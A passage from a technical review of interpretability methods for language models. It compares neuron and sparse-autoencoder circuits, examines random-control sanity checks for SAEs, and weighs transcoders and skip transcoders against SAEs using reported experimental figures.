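Better attribution alone would probably not have been enough. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to the agreement task in Pythia-70M, following the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and still needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the performance. The models differ, but this suggests moving from $y$ to $h$ mattered more.

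### Unpaired prompts, other models and edges

Most text has no natural counterpart that differs in only one property. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search with only the original prompts, measuring each node's change from zero instead of from its value on a counterpart. Neuron circuits again needed far fewer nodes than MLP output circuits, and RelP again found smaller circuits than integrated gradients. The evaluation still used the counterparts, and was based on the difference between the scores of the two verb forms.

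In Gemma 2 2B, using neurons instead of MLP outputs shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100, as in Llama, and Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Neurons came close to the SAEs in these models, a weaker result than in Llama. Widening the 2B model's SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference to the size of their circuits.

All these figures count only nodes, with every connection between them left intact. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections as well, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A circuit with relatively few neurons can therefore still have many connections to explain. They did not run this test on SAE features, so the result doesn't favour either kind of unit.

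### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both steps in a Claude model, using attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoder features. Arora and colleagues later looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

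For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose RelP scores were at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. From these they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a constant. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Turning down a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the dataset's 50 questions.

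Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 leaves room for wishful selection, though the steering results partly guard against this. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the human judgement. Its program groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the answer, and a language model then describes each group. The model being studied originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

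### How far the result extends

Subject-verb agreement is an easy case for a small circuit. The prompts in a template have the same structure, and mean ablation preserves whatever they have in common. For example, the circuit can leave out the neurons that detect that a verb should come next, because their average values already carry that information. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to tell singular from plural, which is only part of predicting the verb. Arora and colleagues also tried setting the removed nodes to zero, which removes the shared information, and neurons remained the most compact choice, but the task was still to choose between two verb forms.

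Results on more varied text are less favourable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for 30 passages and computed each graph's replacement score, which measures how much of the input's influence on the output passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons scored lower than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than transcoders trained with TopK. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe Arora and colleagues' finding as holding "in some settings".

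The size of a circuit also depends on the method used to find it. Taking the top-ranked nodes gives a circuit that works, but the ranking may miss a smaller one. SAE features needed fewer nodes than neurons with integrated gradients, but about the same number with RelP. A method that ranked SAE features more accurately might again find smaller circuits with them than with neurons. On the other hand, the SAE circuits in this comparison could include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't need.

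A node count does not measure how easily the nodes can be explained. Arora and colleagues left 12 neurons out of their case studies because they were active in every dataset and at many token positions. Some neurons with a clear role had misleading descriptions. In a study of addition, the activity of one neuron separated sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly, but its automatic description was about years in texts on US presidents. Another neuron, from the agreement task, had a vague description about qualities and categories. When Arora and colleagues read the examples, they found that it fired on plural nouns in several languages. Some of the difficulty in explaining neurons therefore comes from poor descriptions.

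The neurons are probably part of the problem too. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories, including one that could use only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block on any token. Its neurons scored 87% on auto-interpretation, where guessing scores 50%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. An ordinary model with as many neurons scored only 67%, so the difference came mainly from the limit on active neurons. The sparse model also had small circuits. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12. Small circuits of explainable neurons are possible, but a model trained in the usual way may have small circuits whose neurons are much harder to explain.

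## Do trained sparse autoencoders beat random controls?

High scores are evidence for an SAE only if units that had learned nothing would score lower. Researchers test this with random controls, but they use that term for three different experiments.

| Control | Random part | Trained part | What a score equal to the SAE's would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | the units | none | The measure does not depend on learning the units |
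| Partly frozen SAE | the encoder or the decoder | the other half | The measure does not depend on learning the frozen half |
| SAE on a random network | the network's weights | the whole SAE | The measure does not depend on what the network learned |

A low score for a control rules out only one explanation of the SAE's success. In the 2023 comparison with principal components, for example, SAE features were much easier to explain than random directions in the early layers. Training the units therefore helped, but the features might still have reflected patterns in the text more than anything the network had learned. A high score on a random network does not show that the SAE has failed, because such a network still computes something, which the SAE may describe accurately.

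### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They counted a direction as recovered if an SAE feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. They tried four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each token) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones).

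The preprint abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. The ICML 2026 abstract is more precise, reporting that three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The preprint abstract concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", while the ICML abstract makes the milder claim that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

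In this test some features were far more common than others, as in real language models, and the SAEs recovered only the most common ones. Common features account for a disproportionate share of the variance, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. The task was therefore solvable, and the failures reflect particular designs or training settings rather than a limit on SAEs in general. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success carries over to real activations, where TopK did no better than the other designs against the frozen baselines.

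They had also made the features fire independently, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features. On these data, Korznikov and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest SAE feature. TopK with 20 active features explained 90% of the variance, with an average similarity of 0.64. BatchTopK with 100 active features explained almost as much, 89%, but its average similarity was only 0.49. Ranking the eight SAEs they tested by variance explained still gives nearly the same order as ranking them by similarity, with one neighbouring pair swapped.

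### Freezing part of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The encoder learns freely.
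- In the frozen encoder, a random projection determines when each feature fires, and only the decoder learns.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active features. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. The causal editing scores come from the *RAVEL* test, in which an edit that changes nothing also scores about 0.5.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
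|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

All four versions have the same number of active features and a width of 73,728 features, so their codes take about the same number of bits, roughly 3,700 per token by the simple formula. This is one of the few comparisons at equal description cost. The trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the soft-frozen decoder, 43% for the frozen decoder and 53% for the frozen encoder. A frozen decoder takes almost no bits to send, while the trained one adds about 270 bits per token when spread over 10 million tokens. Those bits would be enough for about 12 more active features, which are unlikely to close the gap.

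Korznikov and colleagues put more weight on the other measures. They report in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures use the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure, and all three baselines fall further behind when the probe can use five features instead of one.

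As a test of interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by detection. The trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88. About 30% of features scored above 0.7 with the frozen encoder.

### What the frozen SAEs still learn

One part of a partly frozen SAE is still trained on the data, so its units are not fully random. Auto-interpretation and sparse probing do not use the decoder, so freezing it is a weak control for them. The frozen encoder is the proper control, and it does clearly worse than the trained SAE on both. Causal editing does use the decoder, so the frozen decoder is the more relevant control there. It scores 0.554, which is much closer to the score of an edit that changes nothing than to the trained SAE's 0.720.

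Still, an SAE with a frozen random encoder keeps about 60% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing when the probe uses one feature, and about two-thirds when it uses five. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary: among tens of thousands of features, a few will track any given concept by chance, and the probe uses labels to find them. They give the same explanation for the auto-interpretation results, but it works less well there because the features were sampled at random rather than chosen as the best.

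The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that rivals the trained SAE on both interpretability and editing, so it matters how random its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 features could reach an arbitrary concept's direction is below one in $10^{315}$. They conclude that the SAE must do well by combining nearly fixed random directions, which they call lazy training. In support, they report that after 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to their starting values, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

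But the calculation concerns exact matches, and a feature can learn a lot about a concept without matching it exactly. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the constraint allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u .$$

In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every concept's direction is almost perpendicular to $r$, so the feature can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen decoder is therefore more like a noisy learned decoder than a random one. Its scores show that the tests tolerate a lot of noise in the directions, but not that learning them is unnecessary.

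The results for other layers and models are harder to interpret. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on causal editing. The baselines match the trained SAE there because no version does much better than making no edit. In Llama, the soft-frozen decoder differed significantly from the trained SAE only in variance explained. But its probing scores varied by up to 0.046 between runs, so a real difference of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

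The tests may also be too insensitive. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked the *SAEBench* metrics in three ways: how much a score changes when the same SAE is retested, whether it tracks the recovery of known features in artificial data, and whether it distinguishes earlier from later stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one check. One of them was the removal of spurious correlations, the test on which SAEs had their largest proportional lead over neurons. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable metric, but even it had trouble separating variants of one SAE design. If the metrics can't detect real differences, neither a tie with a frozen baseline nor a narrow win over neurons or principal components is strong evidence about the quality of SAEs.

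Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train all three baselines and report the gap on each metric. They did not test transcoders or crosscoders, and they consider how to design suitable random baselines for these an open problem.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

One control is to train an SAE on an untrained network with random weights. Bricken and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a one-layer transformer. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. Auto-interpretation scores clearly separated the random network from the trained one.

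Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of its training, before any learning;
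- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the output matrix left in place;
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scoring gave similar results, and the SAEs reconstructed activations from random networks about as well as those from trained networks. Behavioural error did not help distinguish the two, because a random network already predicts so badly that replacing its activations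 can't make its predictions much worse.

The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, in line with the 2023 result. This may be partly because the SAEs were always 64 times as wide as the residual stream. An SAE for Pythia-6.9B therefore has about 262,000 features, and the average feature fires on roughly one token in 8,000, compared with one in 1,000 for Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues suggest that features in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes the scorer's task easier whatever the network has learned.

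The noise control is informative because its weights are the trained ones. It scored near chance, whereas networks with random weights scored well as long as a given token always had the same embedding. This suggests that much of the score comes from recognising tokens, and a random network can pass on the identity of a token perfectly well. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the active concepts, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

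$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The multiplication changes the directions, but the same sparse list $z$ still describes the data, so an SAE can still look for it. Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed random Gaussian vectors through an untrained MLP, SAEs could describe the output with fewer active features than the input at the same error. They leave open whether preserving sparse structure or adding it matters more in transformers.

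### Where trained networks differ

Features can differ considerably even when their average scores are similar. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on the token "papers" has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise.

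In random networks, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse explanations, but some features in trained networks fired on many different tokens and could still be explained well. Average scores hide these features among the many that respond to one or two words.

Some of the explanations for random networks were also plainly wrong. One feature's strongest activations were all on the fragment "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the automatic explanation described people or organisations with authority over something. Such cases suggest a fault in the explainer as well as in the average.

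Contributors to an online discussion of the paper, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made much the same point. Features that fire on a single token are the easiest for a language model to explain and predict, so any SAE with many of them scores well. One contributor was willing to bet that features from random networks would be much worse in quality than those from real ones. Heap and colleagues largely agree with this reading. They say they are not claiming that SAEs capture only what a random network contains, and they changed the paper's title from one about SAEs interpreting random transformers to one about the metrics.

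Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, who used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces, doesn't have to be rare or correspond to any token. That makes chess a better test of what the network has learned, since an SAE can't do well just by identifying the input.

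Retraining the SAE with different random seeds is another way to look for doubtful features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which rarely reappeared contributed little to reconstruction and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments.

### Moving activations along a feature's direction

Causal tests avoid explanations altogether. One approach is to push an activation along a unit's direction $d$,

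$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d ,$$

and measure how much the model's predictions change as the distance $\alpha$ grows. If SAE features are variables that the network uses, a push along one should change the output more than a push of the same length in a random direction. Jack Lindsey, at Anthropic, found in early 2024 that it did. But Wes Gurnee found at about the same time that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction also changed the predictions much more than moving it the same distance at random. This was puzzling, because the reconstruction error is supposed to be what the SAE failed to explain, not something the network is especially sensitive to.

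Both comparisons used directions drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random push is mostly along directions in which activations vary little. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used a stricter control. They drew two random vectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and pushed along $x_1 - x_2$. An earlier control by Heimersheim and Mendel pushed from the original activation toward a random one. This partly erases the original activation, and the erasure has a large effect of its own.

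Lee and Heimersheim tested these directions on about 2 million tokens in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, choosing SAE features that were not active in the text. Features from every SAE changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with the stricter control, some features had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the SAE. Features from SAEs with fewer active features had larger effects. The reconstruction errors had about the same effect as the stricter control in this layer, so they no longer looked unusual, though the match was less close in some other layers.

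The original result therefore holds against a weak control but not reliably against a strong one. A longer write-up of the experiments by Daniel (2024) adds that SAEs with fewer active features may have larger effects simply because their directions lie closer to the leading principal components. However, the stricter control also carries meaning. If activations are sums of concept directions, so is the difference between two real activations. Lee and Heimersheim found that such differences had almost the same effect as their Gaussian version. An SAE feature that only matches this control may therefore still be one of the network's variables.

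The size of an effect also does not show whether the model is behaving normally. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and compared them with real ones. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes to the activation barely affect the output. Artificial activations did not behave like real ones when they were built without regard to how features occur together. Matching the features' statistics and geometry made them more similar, but the plateaus were still missing, so a list of active features seems to leave out something that the network responds to.

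Another control compares features with random ones from the same SAE, which holds the training and the dictionary fixed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies it to a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of stock-index options, where the relevant concepts are known in advance. The usual procedure found five groups of features that matched known concepts and reappeared across training seeds. When the experimenters altered the features one at a time, only one group changed the forecasts more than randomly chosen features did. This group, which tracked how an option's strike price compares with the current price, had about 4.5 times the effect of its random baseline. Linear probes could still recover four of the other concepts from the SAE's code, so the SAE represented information that the forecasts did not detectably depend on in this test.

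## Do transcoders and skip transcoders beat sparse autoencoders?

An SAE can pick up information that the network never uses, because it is trained only to reconstruct activations. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, so we might expect its features to be closer to the network's own computation. In the main comparison, plain transcoders' features are easier to explain than those of SAEs trained on the MLP output, but plain transcoders damage the model's predictions slightly more. Transcoders with a skip path damage the predictions less than the SAEs do.

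### Copying an output or computing it

An SAE on the MLP output computes its code from the output $y$, and a transcoder computes its code from the input $x$. Because $y$ depends only on $x$, a powerful enough encoder could compute the SAE's code from $x$, but both encoders here are just one linear map followed by a threshold. The SAE starts from a vector that thousands of neurons have already computed, while the transcoder's encoder has to do that computation itself. At the same width and active count, the two codes take the same number of bits, so the transcoder has to do a harder task with equally long codes.

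A transcoder makes an MLP's computation easier to trace than SAEs do. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a transcoder as a much wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer but dense input and output. Suppose, as in an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, that an SAE feature before the MLP fires on Polish surnames and seems to activate a feature after it. The strength of this link is a gradient through the MLP, which changes from one input to the next, so a researcher who has studied one sentence can't tell whether English surnames would activate the later feature in another. With transcoders, the direct link between features in different layers is a fixed dot product.

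To see how much these links reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responded to without reading any text on which it fired. They traced it back to earlier features for semicolons, surnames, opening brackets and years such as 1971. They guessed that it fired on semicolons in parenthetical citations, then confirmed this by reading the text.

### Why sparse transcoders have low rank

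Let $S$ be the set of $k$ features that are active on an input $x$. For changes to $x$ that are too small to switch any feature on or off, a plain transcoder is a linear map plus a constant. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} d_i\,e_i^{\top} ,$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Each term has rank one, so the sum has rank at most $k$. The Jacobian of an MLP with ReLU neurons has the same form, but the sum covers every neuron that is switched on, which may be thousands.

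The input to a block the size of Gemma 2 2B's can change in 2,304 independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active features doesn't respond to small changes in at least 2,272 of them, though the MLP may respond to every one. The skip path adds $W_{\text{skip}}$, which can have any rank, to the transcoder's Jacobian on every input.

As an extreme example, suppose a block halved its input. A skip transcoder could reproduce this exactly with $W_{\text{skip}} = \tfrac{1}{2}I$ and no active features, whereas a plain transcoder would have to approximate each dense output vector with a sum of 32 directions. Real blocks are not linear, but the skip path can model the linear part of their behaviour, leaving the features to describe the rest.

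An SAE's output is also a sum of $k$ directions, but an SAE can't use a skip path. Its input and target are the same vector, so a linear path would copy that vector and make the features unnecessary. A skip transcoder therefore differs from an SAE in both its training task and its linear path. Separating the effects of these differences requires a plain transcoder as well.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tested the skip path on Google's Gemma 3 models. It lowered reconstruction error at a given number of active features, both for transcoders and for cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt in the 1-billion-parameter model, it also reduced the number of features needed to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction. They did not report a comparison between transcoders and SAEs.

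### Legibility and loss in four models

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on four models, and plain transcoders on the smallest. All used TopK and were trained on 8 billion tokens to match the MLP output. The number of active features, $k$, was 32, 64 or 128. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations, using 500 features per condition for fuzzing and detection but only 50 for simulation, which takes more computation. The table's last column gives the behavioural error as the rise in cross-entropy.

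| Model and width | $k$ | Units | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 32 | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| | | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 64 | SAE | 71.8% | 67.2% | 0.30 | 0.79% |
| | | Transcoder | 83.7% | 77.5% | – | 1.46% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.9% | 81.1% | 0.42 | 0.59% |
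| Pythia-410M, 65,536 | 32 | SAE | 78.4% | 72.7% | 0.35 | 0.49% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 89.5% | 83.8% | 0.51 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072 | 32 | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 | 1.50% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072 | 32 | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M at $k = 32$, the skip transcoder beats the SAE on both fuzzing score and loss, while the plain transcoder beats it only on fuzzing score. All three dictionaries have codes of about 704 bits per token by the simple formula, which leaves out the skip path. Most of the gain in legibility comes from the new training task, since switching from an SAE to a plain transcoder raises the fuzzing score by nearly 11 points and adding the skip path raises it by only one more. The switch to a plain transcoder makes the loss slightly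 worse, so the improvement in loss comes entirely from the skip path, which cuts the rise in loss from 1.23% to 0.73%.

In Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder matches the SAE in the first layer but explains 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points less of the variance in all five later layers that Paulo and colleagues tested. The skip transcoder explains the most variance in every layer tested.

Doubling the plain transcoder's active features from 32 to 64 should have made the model's loss rise less, but the rise grew from 1.23% to 1.46%. The training run may have gone badly, so the size of the plain transcoder's disadvantage at $k = 64$ is doubtful. Paulo and colleagues report that plain transcoders generally had higher interpretability scores than SAEs at the same loss, across all the widths and numbers of active features they tried.

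In the three larger models, the skip transcoder beats the SAE on every measure in the table, but its lead varies. On fuzzing, it leads by 11 points in Pythia-410M and by 4 in Gemma. Gemma shows the largest improvement on loss, but part of the skip transcoder's advantage in that model probably comes from how poor the SAEs were. These SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the four layers tested, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. The public SAE that Ye and colleagues used on layer 13 of the same model explained 70%, though with about three times as many active features. In Llama, where the SAEs explained 58% to 93% of the variance, the two methods increased loss by the same amount in layers 12 and 14.

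### Where the gain in legibility comes from

Transcoders' higher scores extend beyond each feature's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of transcoder features lost accuracy more slowly than explanations of SAE features as the activations got weaker. The scorer also produced fewer false positives for transcoder features than for SAE features.

In this comparison, the transcoder's features read from the MLP input, while the SAE's read from the output. Auto-interpretation tests when a feature fires, so the transcoder's features may be easier to explain because legible features are easier to find in the input, rather than because of the transcoder's training task. An SAE trained on the MLP input would help to settle this, but Paulo and colleagues did not include one.

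Dunefsky and colleagues did use such an SAE, in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They mixed 50 randomly chosen features from it with 50 from a plain transcoder, then rated each feature by looking at its strongest activations, without knowing which method had produced it.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
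| Interpretable, but fires on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The last row is a subset of the first. The overall ratings are too close to separate the methods, so reading from the input may explain much of the difference that Paulo and colleagues found. But the SAE had many more features that detected only one token, and those are the easiest to explain. The transcoder had 35 interpretable features that depended on context, and the SAE had 22. This suggests that the training task affects what the features represent, even if it hardly changes how many people can explain.

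### Probing and absorption

Paulo and colleagues found little difference between SAEs and skip transcoders on sparse probing. They describe the skip transcoders as slightly ahead in later layers, which is true of Pythia-160M (73.7% to 69.0% in layer 10). In Gemma, however, the SAE was ahead by up to 4 points in all three layers for which they give both scores. Even a tie is somewhat surprising, because a transcoder is trained only to predict the MLP output, not to preserve the information in its input.

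Paulo and colleagues also describe absorption as similar for the two methods, but their measurements are too noisy to establish this. In layer 14 of Llama, absorption was 0.1% for the SAE and 52% for the skip transcoder. In the first layer, it was 81% for the SAE and 5% for the skip transcoder. Many of the other scores have margins of error of around 20 points. They had no reason to expect transcoders to do better here, because transcoders are still trained to be sparse, which encourages absorption.

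Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and train skip transcoders instead. This recommendation does not cover SAEs that describe the residual stream directly. They point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a model of the stream after the block, because the block adds its output to the stream. But the converted transcoder's features still describe only what the block contributed, while an SAE on the stream also describes information from earlier layers.

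### Conflicting results for plain transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues reported more favourable results for plain transcoders in 2024. They compared transcoders with SAEs on the MLP output, using one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained both at several strengths of the sparsity penalty and plotted the model's loss against the active count. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones.

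*Gemma Scope* (2024), the technical report on Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2, gives the opposite result. In the 2-billion-parameter model, transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did with the same number of active features. The two were trained the same way, except that the transcoders did not start with matching encoder and decoder weights and did not subtract the decoder's bias from their input. Both changes were needed because a transcoder's input and output are different kinds of vector.

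The report suggests several possible reasons for the reversal. Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models, or may work less well on gated MLP blocks, which Gemma has and GPT-2 does not. JumpReLU or other changes in training since the earlier study may have improved SAEs more than transcoders. Either team may also have made a programming error.

| Study | Models | Sparsity method | Rise in loss, compared with SAEs at the same active count |
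|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and 1.4B | L1 penalty | Plain transcoder equal or lower |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | Plain transcoder higher |
| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK | Plain transcoder higher, skip transcoder lower |
| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | TopK | Skip transcoder lower (no plain transcoder) |

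The plain transcoder also did slightly worse than the SAE on Pythia-160M, which is small and has no gated blocks, so neither scale nor gating can fully explain the gap. A programming error in *Gemma Scope* is also less likely, since another team, using its own code, found a result in the same direction.

It seems more likely that the SAEs in the earlier study were weak. Dunefsky and colleagues had limited computing power, so they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs. They acknowledge that the SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders with better settings. They also used no method for preventing dead features, which never fire and waste part of the dictionary. Later training methods address this problem, and SAEs may have gained more from them than transcoders did.

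In both recent results for plain transcoders, those with modern training damage the model's predictions slightly more than SAEs do at the same active count. The result that skip transcoders do less damage does not conflict with *Gemma Scope*, whose transcoders had no skip path.

### A network whose units are known

None of these experiments shows whether either method finds the units that the network itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues could test this in the small language model that they trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at once. If $v_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$ and $a_i$ its activation, the output of a block is exactly

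$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad |S(x)| = 8, \quad a_i \geq 0 .$$

This is the structure an SAE assumes, and the true directions $v_i$ are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a plain transcoder, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, on the middle layer of the five. For every true vector, they found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity, and they averaged these similarities.

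| Method | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder's error is 3.8 times lower and its average similarity is 52.6% higher at the same width and number of active features. The ranking stayed the same with 4 or 16 active features, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, over three training runs each.

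The difference in similarity is larger than the percentage suggests, because similarity should be measured from chance rather than from zero. Among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions, the closest to any given vector would have a similarity of roughly 0.24. The SAE is therefore about 0.23 above chance and the transcoder about 0.47. The transcoder is still well short of a perfect match, although it explains 99% of the variance.

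Korznikov and colleagues find it striking that the transcoder does better, because it has to compute an output that the SAE receives directly. They suggest this is because an SAE can reach a low error using directions that help reconstruction but play no part in the computation, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the block's behaviour.

The amortisation gap is another possible explanation, since the transcoder arguably has the easier task in this network. The block computes its activations with one linear map, a ReLU and a TopK rule. A TopK transcoder has the same form, so it could in principle copy the block's weights and reach zero error. The SAE has to work out which 8 neurons produced a 256-dimensional sum, and a simple encoder may be unable to do that even with a perfect decoder.

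Korznikov and colleagues answer this concern by pointing to their other configurations, in which the transcoder does not have exactly the same form as the block. But those configurations change only how many of the largest activations are kept, or how they are chosen. They still use one linear map from the block's input to the block's number of units, so they still closely match it.

### Does the result carry over to ordinary networks?

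The transcoder's reconstruction advantage in the sparse network does not seem to carry over to Pythia-160M. The plain transcoder's error was almost four times lower than the SAE's in the sparse network, but slightly higher in Pythia-160M. An ordinary MLP has many neurons active at once, so no transcoder with 32 active features can copy it exactly, and the SAE's access to the MLP's finished output becomes an advantage again.

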